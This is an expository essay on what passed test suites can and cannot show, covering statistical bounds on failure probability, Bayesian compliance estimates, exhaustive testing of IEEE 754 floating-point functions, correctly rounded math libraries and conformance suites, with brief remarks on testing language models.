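# Testing in place of proof: from IEEE 754 floating-point suites to AI models

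## What a passed test suite shows

Software testing means running a system on selected inputs and checking the outputs. It is the usual source of confidence in a system that nobody has proved correct, whether it is a processor's arithmetic unit, an aircraft's flight-control program or a language model. If an implementation of computer arithmetic passes a billion tests without one wrong answer, how likely is it to be wrong?

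A passed test suite can limit how often an implementation is likely to give a wrong answer in use. If a billion tests pass, that rate is below about three in a billion, at 95% confidence, as long as the tests resemble actual use. The tests alone can't give a probability that the implementation fails on at least one input. Estimating that also requires a belief about the implementation held before testing, and for some reasonable beliefs, a billion passes barely change the estimate.

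### Specifications, oracles and proofs

A test needs a specification, which states what counts as correct output for each input. The specification for addition is a line of mathematics, but for a chatbot it may be a policy of many pages, or nobody may have written it down. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a reference program, a person or another model, and it can be wrong. The input space is the set of all inputs the system can receive, and the operating distribution is how often each occurs in real use. For example, a pocket calculator can receive any pair of numbers that fits on its display, but in a shop it mostly receives prices.

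Probability applies to software failures because a program's inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. Some inputs trigger a fault and most don't, so errors occur at random even though the program itself is fixed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out. A program is correct or incorrect with respect to its specification from its first day, and to that extent they call software reliability meaningless. The failure probability, p, is the chance that one use, drawn from a stated distribution, gives a wrong output. It depends on both the program and the distribution, so the same faulty program can have a very different p in a bank than in a physics laboratory.

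The alternative to testing is formal proof, a machine-checkable derivation that a model of the system meets its specification on every input covered, not just on a sample. A proof can still mislead. The blog post *complementary validation* (2008) recalls the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code, that he had only proved it correct, not tried it. Machine checking removes most errors in the reasoning, but people still write the specification and can get it wrong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* includes an unintended example. Its author wrote a function that returns the list element before a given item x (or the last element, if x comes first), along with a property for a proof tool to check. On the list a, r, x, r the function correctly returns r, but the property is false for that answer. The tool failed to verify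 the code, and the author noticed the flaw in the property only while checking the essay for errors. This mistake blocked a proof, but a property that accepted wrong answers would have allowed a faulty program to be verified.

For *When Double Rounding is Correct* (2026), Saiki, Zorn and colleagues transcribed their definitions and theorem statements by hand into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and then had language models write the proofs. The checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a reader who wants to rely on the result has most reason to examine the statements that people transcribed.

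### Two systems under test

*Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) describes floating-point numbers as the most common way of approximating real numbers in computers. Each has a sign, a whole number called the significand, and an exponent, and its value is the significand times a power of two. Because the significand has a limited number of binary digits, there are gaps between neighbouring values, and the gaps widen as the numbers grow. A significand of three binary digits can represent 4, 5, 6 and 7 exactly, but from 8 to 14 it can represent only the even numbers. IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, defines several formats, including binary16, binary32 and binary64, which occupy 16, 32 and 64 bits.

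In the three-digit format the sum 4 + 5 has no exact representation, since 9 falls halfway between 8 and 10, so the result depends on the rounding rule. Saiki and colleagues describe the five rules that IEEE 754 defines. Two pick the nearest value and differ only on ties, and three always round in a fixed direction (up, down or towards zero). The common rule "to nearest, ties to even" gives 8, which has the even significand, while rounding up gives 10. Correct rounding means returning the representable number that the rounding rule selects for the exact mathematical result. *Dekker's floating point number system and compensated summation algorithms* (2026) calls this the "as if" rule, because the machine must behave as if it had first computed the result to infinite precision and then rounded once. The standard requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division,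 square root and fused multiply-add (a product plus a third number, with a single rounding at the end). Most programming languages don't guarantee it for functions such as the exponential.

This is close to ideal for testing, because every input has one right answer, down to the last bit, and a slower program with more digits can work it out. But that program, the oracle, can itself give a wrong answer if it rounds once to the higher precision and again to the target precision. For example, 1.349 rounds directly to 1.3, but rounding it first to 1.35 and then applying ties-to-even gives 1.4. The paper by Saiki and colleagues examines when this double rounding is harmless.

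A language model is harder to test than floating-point arithmetic. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. To answer a prompt, the software around the model computes those probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The same prompt therefore generally produces different answers on different occasions, and it may pass a test once and fail it later even if nothing has changed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, which is too many to list. The oracle may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, but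 none of these determines whether an answer is correct as conclusively as arithmetic does.

This also means that "one use" must be defined before p has a value. Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt and study the randomness of the answer. Others treat both the prompt and the answer as random. Either definition is legitimate, but they give different values of p.

### The bound from failure-free tests

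Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operating distribution, and each has the same unknown chance p of exposing a wrong output. One test passes with probability 1 − p. Since the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all n tests pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Butler and Finelli use this model for software in service, where the chance of at least one failure over n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

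Now suppose all n tests have passed. Small values of p make this unremarkable and large ones make it very surprising. To draw a line, the tester picks a small number α, commonly 0.05, and sets aside every p under which a clean run would have had a chance below α. The border case satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = α.

Taking the n-th root and rearranging gives the largest value that survives, so that

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

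We can simplify the border case by taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about −ln α / n. At α = 0.05, −ln α is 2.996, or about 3. So after n clean tests, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". The bound is about 1% after 300 clean tests and about three in a billion after a billion.

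Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra tests. The numerator becomes 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so going from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many tests. Lowering p is more expensive, because under this model a tenfold reduction always takes ten times as many tests.

A 95% upper confidence bound is computed from test results by a method that gives a value below the true p in at most 5% of repetitions. If a system's true p is above 3/n, it produces a clean run less than 5% of the time, so a tester who reports 3/n after clean runs will seldom report it for such a system. This does not mean that this particular system's p has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Calculating that chance would require an assumption about how good such systems usually are.

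If some tests fail, the same reasoning carries over. Let x be the number of failures among n tests. The upper bound u is now the value of p at which x failures or fewer would have probability α:

Σ (from j = 0 to x) C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α,

where C(n, j) counts the ways of choosing which j of the n tests fail. With x = 0 only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = α. A computer solves the general case in an instant. For large n the 95% bounds are as follows.

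| Failures in n tests | Observed rate | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 5/n | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 10/n | 17.0/n |

This is the upper half of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The full interval, in the form that Nazeri and colleagues give, uses α/2 at the upper end and also has a lower end, the value of p at which x or more failures would have probability α/2. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n at 95%. Two reports on the same clean run can therefore give 3/n and 3.7/n and both be correct. Statisticians call the interval exact because it is based directly on the binomial distribution. Its coverage is never below the stated level and is often above it. The textbook approximation based on the normal distribution does badly here because, with no failures, its interval has zero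 width, which would imply that p is known to be exactly zero.

### What the bound depends on

The formulas contain n, x and α but not the size of the input space. Addition in binary16 has about four billion possible pairs of inputs and addition in binary64 has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, yet a billion random tests without a failure give the same bound of three in a billion for both. Similarly, a poll of a thousand well-chosen respondents is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

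This is good news for anyone who tests large systems, but the bound only limits the share of inputs that give wrong results. If the tester drew pairs uniformly from the binary64 input space, three in a billion of that space is still about 10³⁰ pairs, and all of them could be wrong without contradicting the result.

Several things do carry the bound, and they are all assumptions about how the testing went.

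The draws have to be independent. If every test is a near copy of the first, a billion passes provide about as much evidence as one. An engineer chooses a directed test because she thinks a fault is likely there. It may be the most useful test in the suite for finding errors, but she cannot count it in n because she did not draw it at random. Real test campaigns tend to fall between independence and repetition. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets an assessor keep doubts about independence and then uses the least favourable beliefs compatible with them. These doubts weaken the conclusion when they concern dependence that makes a clean run unlikely from a good system or likely from a bad one.

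*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a sufficiently long run without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a bound on p. This can happen when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent and gives no weight to the system being perfect, because the run increasingly suggests that the tests are correlated rather than that the system is good. If the assessor allows some chance that the system is perfect, confidence instead settles at a level that depends on that chance and on the strength of the doubt. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note from earlier work that even small departures from independence can matter a good deal.

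The tests must also come from the right distribution, because a bound obtained under one distribution holds only for that one. For example, if a tester draws pairs of binary64 bit patterns uniformly at random to test addition, about 95% of the pairs have exponents so far apart that, when rounding to nearest, the smaller number almost never affects the sum. This mostly checks that the machine can return the larger of two numbers, whereas ordinary programs often add numbers of similar size. The mismatch is worse when somebody chooses inputs to cause a failure, or when the system can distinguish tests from real use.

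The bound also depends on the oracle, which decides whether each output is right. If the oracle detects only a fraction d of the wrong outputs, a clean run bounds d × p, so the bound on p is 3/(n × d). That is twice as high if the oracle misses half of the errors, and ten times as high if it misses nine in ten. This is tolerable as long as someone has measured d. It is worse if the oracle misses a whole class of errors, perhaps because the reference program contains the same mistake, since no number of tests then reveals anything about that class. Checking also takes time, and Butler and Finelli remark that deciding whether each answer is right often makes a test much slower than the real-time execution it represents.

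The system also has to stay the same during and after the tests. Butler and Finelli assume that the failure probability p is constant. If it varied with time, they note, it would have to be estimated separately for each moment of interest, which would take even more testing. A small change of settings can be enough to change a language model's failure rate. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt from one model at two "temperatures", a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

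A system usually changes because a test failed and the developers fixed the fault. They would then like to start counting tests again from zero. Strictly, the old results describe a program that no longer exists. But according to Salako and Muhammad, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their calculation, a tester who wants 99% probability that the next 46 demands on the software all succeed must test 4,602 demands if none fails, and 9,229 in total if one does.

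### Failure probability and non-compliance

The bound applies to p, not to the probability of non-compliance, which is the chance that the system violates its specification on at least one input, however rare.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) explains why inputs that hardly ever occur still matter. Over its working life, a multiplier performs almost none of the multiplications it could perform. Its users still need every possible one to be correct, because they don't know in advance which few they will ask for, and they want to reason about "the product" without looking at the particular numbers. A programmer who builds on a component, or an engineer who uses it in a proof, depends on the whole specification, though p may be enough for a user who only wants the payroll to come out right.

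A fixed program whose outputs depend only on its inputs either complies or doesn't, so a probability of non-compliance expresses somebody's uncertainty about which is true. That probability has to start from a prior, which is what the person believed before the tests. In the simplest useful prior, the failure probability p is either 0, if the implementation is compliant, or one particular value q, if it is faulty.

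Suppose the assessor assigns a 90% probability to compliance and takes q to be 10⁻⁶. Out of a million such implementations, 900,000 would be compliant and pass every test. The other 100,000 would be faulty, and each would pass all ten million tests with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 in 100,000. About 4.5 faulty implementations should therefore pass along with the 900,000 compliant ones, so the chance of non-compliance after ten million clean tests is about 5 in a million.

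Now make the suspected fault rarer, with q = 10⁻¹². A faulty implementation passes ten million tests with probability 0.99999, and 99,999 of the 100,000 come through. The chance of non-compliance was 10% before the tests and is 10% after them, to four decimal places. In general, with prior probability π of compliance and n clean tests,

Pr(non-compliant) = (1 − π)(1 − q)ⁿ / [π + (1 − π)(1 − q)ⁿ].

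| Failure probability if faulty (q) | Faulty systems that pass, of 100,000 | Chance of non-compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 4.5 | 0.0005% |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 36,800 | 3.9% |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 90,500 | 9.1% |
| 10⁻¹² | 99,999 | 10.0% |

Every row has the same test record and the same 95% bound on p, three in ten million. The rows differ in what the assessor expects a fault to look like. Testing can nearly rule out faults if they tend to be coarse in this kind of system, but a clean record is only weak evidence that there are none if they can be very fine.

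Of course nobody really believes that a faulty system must have one exact q. Salako and Muhammad treat a more general case. Their assessor states a probability that the software is free of faults, spreads the remainder over several ranges of p without saying how it is distributed inside each range, and then works with the least favourable arrangement. After k clean runs, the lowest probability of being fault-free that fits these beliefs is

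p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ + discounted terms),

where p₁ is the prior probability of no faults, p₂ belongs to the range that starts just above zero, and each higher range enters with its own probability times (1 − y)ᵏ, y being the lower end of that range. As testing goes on the discounted terms vanish. The term p₂ never shrinks, because the faults in that range may be arbitrarily rare. Take an assessor who gives 90% to no faults, 9% to a p between zero and one in a billion, and 1% to anything higher. Unlimited clean testing raises the guaranteed probability of compliance from 90% to 0.90/0.99, which is just under 91%. With only one range, covering everything above zero, it would stay at 90% for ever. To do better the assessor needs evidence of another kind, about how the system was built or what is inside it.

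The opposite extreme is a popular prior that treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It gives almost exactly the 3/n rule, this time as a probability statement about p. Although this prior looks neutral about p, it assigns zero probability to p = 0, and so to full compliance. An assessor who adopts it is therefore certain before the first test that the system is faulty, and no number of passed tests can change that, even as the bound on p keeps tightening.

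The choice of prior can greatly increase the number of test demands required, even for claims about p itself or predictions that rest on it. Littlewood and Wright's figure of 4,602 demands comes from this uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges of p, with borders at one in a million and one in ten thousand, and assumed the worst case within each range. The same claim about the next 46 demands then required 46,861 failure-free demands.

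One observed failure, however, proves non-compliance whatever the prior was, provided that the oracle is right. The post *complementary validation* recommends thinking about the probability of error instead of its possibility. That seems right for p, but the advice is harder to follow for compliance, since the probability may depend mostly on the prior.

### Missed inputs and the exhaustive test

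The same difficulty arises without any prior. Suppose k of the N possible inputs give wrong outputs, and the tester picks n distinct inputs uniformly at random. How likely is the tester to miss all k?

A particular failing input escapes with probability 1 − n/N, the share of the space left untested. Given that it escaped, the next one escapes with nearly the same probability, and so on for all k. As long as k is small compared with the number of untested inputs, the chance of missing all of them is about

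(1 − n/N)ᵏ.

Binary16 addition has roughly 4.3 billion input pairs, so a billion distinct tests cover 23% of them. The tests miss a single failing pair with probability 77%, all of ten failing pairs with probability 7%, and all of twenty with probability 0.5%. For binary64 addition, there would have to be about 10³⁰ failing pairs for a billion tests to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. The size of the input space therefore strongly affects how many wrong inputs may remain, although it does not appear in the bound on p. The two results agree, because 10³⁰ pairs are about three in a billion of the binary64 input space.

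In his best-known remark, Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". In his notes, the remark is a corollary to an argument about black boxes. His university had installed a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ products, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could try only a negligible fraction of them and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the structure of the mechanism into account. He added that the problem is worse for large programs, because if each of N components is correct with probability c, the whole is correct with probability something like cᴺ, which is close to zero for large N unless c is extremely close to one.

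The remark has one exception. When n = N, the formula gives a zero chance of missing anything, for any k. An exhaustive test, which covers every input in the input space, therefore does show the absence of bugs and amounts to a proof by cases. It can also take fewer tests than random testing. A tester who draws inputs with repetition needs about 3N draws for a 95% chance of catching a single failing input, whereas going through the list in order takes N tests and is certain to catch it. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* mentions a useful way to combine testing with proof. If someone can prove that the inputs in each class either all pass or all fail, one test per class is enough. A finite list of tests can then cover an infinite input space, though most of the assurance comes from the proof.

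An exhaustive test needs a reliable oracle, an unchanged system, and outputs that depend only on the listed inputs. It does not require knowing the operating distribution, assuming independence, or choosing a prior. A program that keeps state from earlier inputs has a much larger input space than its interface shows, because that state counts as part of the input. A language model that samples its answers can give different outputs for the same prompt, so there is no single output to check for each prompt.

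The exception's usefulness depends on the speed of the hardware. At a billion multiplications per second, one machine would compute Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ products in a little under seven months, and a few hundred machines could finish them in a day.

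## Testing every input in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic

The number of bits in the input mostly determines whether an exhaustive test is practical, because each extra bit doubles the number of cases. The table gives the counts for common operations and the time one machine needs at a billion tests a second. Fused multiply-add is the usual three-operand operation.

| Input | Cases | Time at 10⁹ tests a second |
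|---|---|---|
| Two 8-bit operands, or one binary16 operand | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 66 microseconds |
| Two binary16 operands, or one binary32 operand | 2³² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4.3 seconds |
| Three binary16 operands | 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 days |
| Two binary32 operands, or one binary64 operand | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Three binary32 operands | 2⁹⁶ ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹² years |
| Two binary64 operands | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |
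| Three binary64 operands | 2¹⁹² ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 2 × 10⁴¹ years |

A thousand machines would cut the 585 years to seven months. No plausible amount of hardware helps with the rows below that.

A billion tests a second is optimistic if the machine also has to check the answers. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes testing an in-service control algorithm at 320 cases a second on each processor core. The oracle, an executable version of the formal specification, took most of that time, and the algorithm alone ran about a million cases a second. Even at 320 cases a second per core, a 32-core machine would finish 2³² cases in five days.

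Ashmore also suggests a partial version for software with too many inputs to test them all. Suppose a monitor has to put a system into a safe state under certain conditions, and only a few million inputs meet those conditions. Testing all of those inputs can show that the monitor never fails to act when it should, but ruling out false alarms would need a separate argument.

### Functions with one 32-bit input

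In 2014 the programmer Bruce Dawson argued in the title of a blog post that there are only four billion floats (the usual programming name for binary32 numbers), so programmers should test them all. His examples were library functions for rounding to whole numbers, some of which gave wrong answers. Testing every bit pattern took about ninety seconds, according to his figure quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the post. One participant said that a repaired version of "ceil", which rounds up to a whole number, was right on everything except NaNs, the special values that stand for "not a number". A test that skipped NaNs would have missed the fault.

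The usual way to round a positive number to the nearest whole number is to add 0.5 and drop the fraction, but Frama-C's *Harder than it looks* (2013) warns that this is incorrect. The largest binary32 number below one half is 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵. Adding 0.5 gives an exact sum of 1 − 2⁻²⁵, halfway between the neighbouring binary32 numbers 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and 1. Ties-to-even rounding gives 1, so the function returns 1 instead of 0.

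The trick also fails on odd whole numbers between 2²³ and 2²⁴. Neighbouring binary32 numbers there are one apart, so adding 0.5 creates a tie again, and the function returns the next even number. About four million inputs fail this way, and a tester who draws bit patterns at random should hit one within a few thousand tries. The fault just below one half affects only one input, which a billion random draws would miss about four times in five.

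Programmers also use exhaustive tests to check that a change is harmless. *test double float* is a test file for ggml, a library that runs language models. It tries every finite binary32 input to check that certain calculations give the same results in binary32 as in binary64. The old binary64 version serves as the oracle, so a pass means that the two versions agree, though both could still be wrong.

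A test called "exhaustive" may not cover every input to the routine it tests. Debian's *exhaustive32_64.cpp* converts each of the 2³² binary32 values to binary64, writes it as text and checks that a number-reading routine recovers it. This covers every binary32 value, but only about one in four billion of the values a binary64 routine has to handle.

### Correctly rounded functions

IEEE 754 only recommends correct rounding for functions such as the sine and the exponential, and for decades most libraries did not provide it. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) measured the libraries' errors in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*. They ran the one-operand binary32 functions of thirteen libraries on every input, rounding to nearest, and compared the results with those of GNU MPFR, a library that computes to any chosen number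 of digits. They express errors in units in the last place (ulps), where one ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers near the exact result. A correctly rounded result has an error of at most 0.5 ulp.

| Largest error over all binary32 inputs (ulps) | GNU | Intel | AMD | LLVM | Microsoft | Nvidia CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.561 | 0.546 | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.530 | 1.50 |
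| Exponential | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 1.94 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.27 | 1.82 |

These are true maxima for the versions tested, so they need no confidence level. The square root, which the standard requires to be correctly rounded, was right everywhere. Some less common functions were very inaccurate, with several libraries off by millions of ulps on Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves. A maximum error of 0.5 ulps doesn't prove correct rounding, because a function that breaks a tie the wrong way is also off by exactly 0.5. Gladman and colleagues therefore checked that the square roots also agreed with MPFR.

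A library can pass its own tests and still do poorly in this comparison, because its developers may have chosen a looser specification. According to the GNU C Library's *Errors in Math Functions*, that library's test suite counts most results as errors only if they are off by more than 9 ulps.

Two projects aim to supply functions that are correct on every input. CORE-MATH, written mainly by Alexei Sibidanov and Paul Zimmermann, offers open-source code that existing libraries can adopt. The other is *RLIBM*, from the Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab, whose programmers enumerate the inputs while designing each function. Most libraries compute a function with a polynomial chosen to stay close to its exact value. The RLIBM team instead works out the correctly rounded answer for each input, and then the interval of real numbers that round to that answer. In the three-digit format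 described earlier, anything between 9 and 11 rounds to 10, so if the exact value is 10.9, a polynomial that gives 9.2 is good enough. Each input puts an upper and a lower limit on the polynomial, and a linear-programming solver looks for coefficients that satisfy all the limits.

Jay Lim's doctoral thesis extended this method to several rounding rules and formats. To cover an n-bit format, the polynomial produces a result in a format with two more bits, rounded by a rule called round-to-odd, which replaces any inexact result with the neighbour whose last bit is 1. That bit preserves the fact that the result was inexact, which prevents the double-rounding error described earlier. Lim proved that rounding again then gives the right answer under every standard rule, in the n-bit format and in shorter ones.

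Mainstream libraries have begun to adopt this kind of code. *Time to evaluate the CORE-MATH project?* (2025), a FreeBSD mailing list post, quotes a February 2025 count of 21 correctly rounded binary32 functions in the GNU library. Zimmermann's *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (2025) reported 31 by September. In August 2026, Zimmermann's *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (2026) noted further additions to the GNU and LLVM libraries, and optional correctly rounded versions of some functions in Intel's. According to *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* (Brisebarre, Lauter, Muller and colleagues, 2026), by July 2026 CORE-MATH covered all the binary32 and binary64 functions in C23, the current C standard, except one called compound, and RLIBM covered 16 common binary32 functions.

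### Searching for the hardest inputs

CORE-MATH's binary64 functions have too many possible inputs to test every one. A single binary64 operand has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and checking the sine of a large argument with MPFR takes around 10,000 processor cycles. At that rate, checking every value would take a single 3 GHz core about two million years.

We can avoid this problem by studying the mathematical function instead of the code. A library computes an approximation and rounds it. The rounded answer can be wrong only if a rounding boundary, a point where the rounded result changes, lies between the approximation and the exact value. For rounding to nearest, the boundaries are the midpoints between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and for the other rules they are the floating-point numbers themselves.

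Mikaitis (2025), in *MathBenchmark.jl*, gives an example in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. The value of e^1.46875 is about 4.34380, so rounding it towards zero should give 4.34375, the closest bfloat16 number below it. But an approximation that is too low by 0.0001 falls below 4.34375 and is rounded down to the next bfloat16 number, 4.3125.

Let d be the smallest distance between the exact result and a boundary over all inputs, except the few whose exact result lies on a boundary, which need separate treatment. If the error of the approximation is always below d, no boundary can lie between the approximation and the exact value, so every answer is correctly rounded. A complete search that finds d and a proof that the error stays below it are therefore enough, without running the library function on all 2⁶⁴ inputs. Brisebarre and colleagues list Gappa as a tool that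 helps to prove such error bounds formally.

Computer arithmeticians call the problem of finding d the Table Maker's Dilemma. *Worst Cases for Correct Rounding of the Elementary Functions in Double Precision* (Lefèvre and Muller, 2000) reports the results of a four-year search that settled the major functions on at least part of their range. Over a short enough stretch, a smooth function is almost a straight line. The inputs and the boundaries are both evenly spaced, so finding the inputs whose results are close to a boundary means finding points of a regular grid that are close to a line. Lefèvre's algorithm does this without visiting every input. A later method, SLZ, uses a polynomial instead of a line and can cover longer stretches.

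Both methods work only when neighbouring inputs have similar results, which isn't the case for the sine of very large numbers. Near the top of the binary64 range, neighbouring numbers are 2⁹⁷¹ apart. The sine of 2¹⁰²³ is about 0.563, and the sine of the next number up is about −0.976. In 2007 Hanrot, Lefèvre, Stehlé and Zimmermann proposed taking the inputs in a different order. In that top range, stepping 15,106,909,301 numbers at a time changes the angle by almost a whole number of turns, so the sine hardly changes between steps. The search then has to cover about 15 billion interleaved sequences of about 300,000 numbers each. This worked, but finishing the search for the sine would have taken about 6,000 core-years.

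Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann (2026), in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, describe completing the job by going back to brute force. They kept the interleaved sequences and replaced the sine along each one with a cubic polynomial. Each new value of a cubic at equally spaced points can be computed from the previous ones with three additions, so checking an input takes a few cycles instead of 10,000. One large server could search all 2⁵² numbers between two neighbouring powers of two in less than four hours, or about 300 billion inputs a second. With 16 servers, the sine took under two weeks.

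They looked for results with at least 43 identical binary digits immediately after the digit that decides the rounding. If those digits behaved like coin tosses, each range of 2⁵² inputs should contain about 1,024 such cases, and they found an average of 1,034. The hardest case for sine had 68 identical digits, so for arguments of 1,024 or more, an approximation accurate to about 123 binary digits always rounds correctly.

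The search program could itself have a bug, but there is some independent evidence that it works. Zimmermann (2025), in *A problem left unsolved by Jean-Michel*, reports that in the top range the search found exactly the 1,038 cases that the older software had found in 2023. He also reports no failures in the LLVM and CORE-MATH versions of the three functions.

Now that the hardest cases for sine, cosine and tangent have been found, they are known over the whole domain for all the common one-operand binary64 functions. The list kept by Brisebarre and colleagues also includes the gamma and error functions, but not the Bessel functions or any function of two operands, such as the power xʸ. Even in binary32, about 2⁶¹ pairs of positive inputs give a power within the format's range. For functions of two operands, Gladman and colleagues found inputs with large errors by repeatedly splitting the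 input space and following the parts with the largest errors seen so far. The largest error found this way is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The hardest cases in formats wider than 64 bits are not all known either.

Lefèvre and colleagues conclude that nothing now prevents the next revision of IEEE 754, due in 2029, from requiring correct rounding for one-operand functions. Their results remove the mathematical obstacle for binary64, at least for the functions on the list. Each library would still need its own proof that its approximation error is small enough.

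### What an exhaustive test still assumes

An exhaustive test is only as reliable as the reference results it checks against. A participant in the Hacker News discussion who had written a dissertation on exhaustive testing of floats came away unconvinced by it, partly because a programmer who writes both the function and the reference can easily make the same mistake twice. This is less of a problem for standard mathematical functions, because MPFR comes from a separate team and uses a different method. LLVM's developers compare their functions with MPFR and other independent libraries. A company's own control software may have no comparable reference.

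The rounding rule is a piece of hidden state that is easy to overlook, because a program can change it but it is not one of a function's operands. Gladman and colleagues found that AMD's hyperbolic tangent was correctly rounded on every binary32 input when rounding to nearest. When rounding towards zero, the same function returned 1 for an input near 9.01, where the correct result is the largest binary32 number below 1. A complete test therefore has to cover every rounding rule in the specification, and with five rules that means 5 × 2³² cases.

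A full test also checks the status flags, because comparing only the returned numbers leaves them untested. An IEEE 754 operation can raise any of five flags, for an invalid operation, division by zero, overflow, underflow or an inexact result. According to the GNU C Library's documentation, the library's functions may raise the underflow and inexact flags even when the returned value does not justify them.

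The result of an exhaustive test also applies only to one combination of compiler and hardware. Some libraries choose a version of a function at startup, depending on the processor. Gladman and colleagues point out that even identical machine code can give different results, because Intel and AMD processors implement certain approximate instructions differently. The compiler matters for the faulty rounding trick, because some older processors can keep intermediate results to more digits. If the compiler uses that feature, the sum just below 1 stays below 1 and the function correctly returns 0. An exhaustive test there would pass on that input, even though the same source code would fail elsewhere.

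### Chips before manufacture, and 8-bit formats

A finished chip can run all 2³² additions of two 16-bit operands in seconds. But its designers want to find errors before they manufacture it, when the circuit is still only a description that other computers simulate. Sergio Marchese of OneSpin Solutions, a vendor of formal verification tools, writes that exhaustive simulation is infeasible even for two 16-bit operands. An article in Semiconductor Engineering calls it impossible.

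Neither article gives a simulation speed. At an assumed 1,000 operations a second, simulating 2³² cases would take 50 days on one computer, or a day on fifty, so "impossible" seems too strong. But the designers would have to repeat the run for each rounding rule and after each change to the circuit, which is a good reason to avoid it. Formal proof can also cover sets of inputs too large to simulate. According to Marchese, engineers at the chip maker Xilinx used it to verify 32-bit multiplication, which has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, within days.

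Many AI chips use numbers so short that engineers can test every input to a single operation. An 8-bit format has at most 256 values, so its multiplication table has at most 65,536 entries, and even a slow simulator can check them all. But neural networks mostly compute long sums of products. A sum of four products of 8-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a sum of a thousand products has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

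Whole-number sums can be verified without testing every possible sequence of inputs. Marchese describes a Tesla driving chip that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits. Each step takes a 32-bit running total and two 8-bit factors, which makes 2⁴⁸ cases. Testing them all takes 3.3 days at a billion a second. If every step is right and only the total carries over to the next, a short proof shows that a sum of any length is right too.

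The same reasoning works for floating-point sums if the specification fixes the order of the additions. Without a fixed order, a sum may have several defensible answers, because each addition rounds its result. In the three-digit format, adding 1 to 8 gives 8, and adding another 1 gives 8 again, but adding the two ones first and then the 8 gives 10.

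## Conformance suites for 64-bit arithmetic

Nobody can test addition on all 2¹²⁸ pairs of binary64 numbers, so engineers use conformance suites, which are collections of cases that a faulty implementation is likely to get wrong. Some suites contain a few thousand fixed cases and others generate millions, but even together they cover a negligible fraction of the pairs.

### Why random operands miss hard cases

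Drawing the operands at random would be simpler. The table shows how often uniformly random binary64 bit patterns produce some cases a careful tester would want to include. Subnormal numbers are nonzero numbers below 2⁻¹⁰²² in magnitude, and they have fewer significant digits than other numbers.

| Case | Chance per random test | Expected number in a billion tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subnormal product | 1 in 80 | 13 million |
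| Pair with a subnormal operand | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| Subnormal sum | 1 in 1.4 million | 700 |
| One of the hardest square roots (positive operands) | 1 in 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0000002 |
| Pair with an infinite operand | 1 in 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0000000002 |

Random tests cover subnormal products well, but a billion of them would almost certainly include no infinities or zeros. A tester can write those cases down by hand, but needs some mathematics to find the hard square roots.

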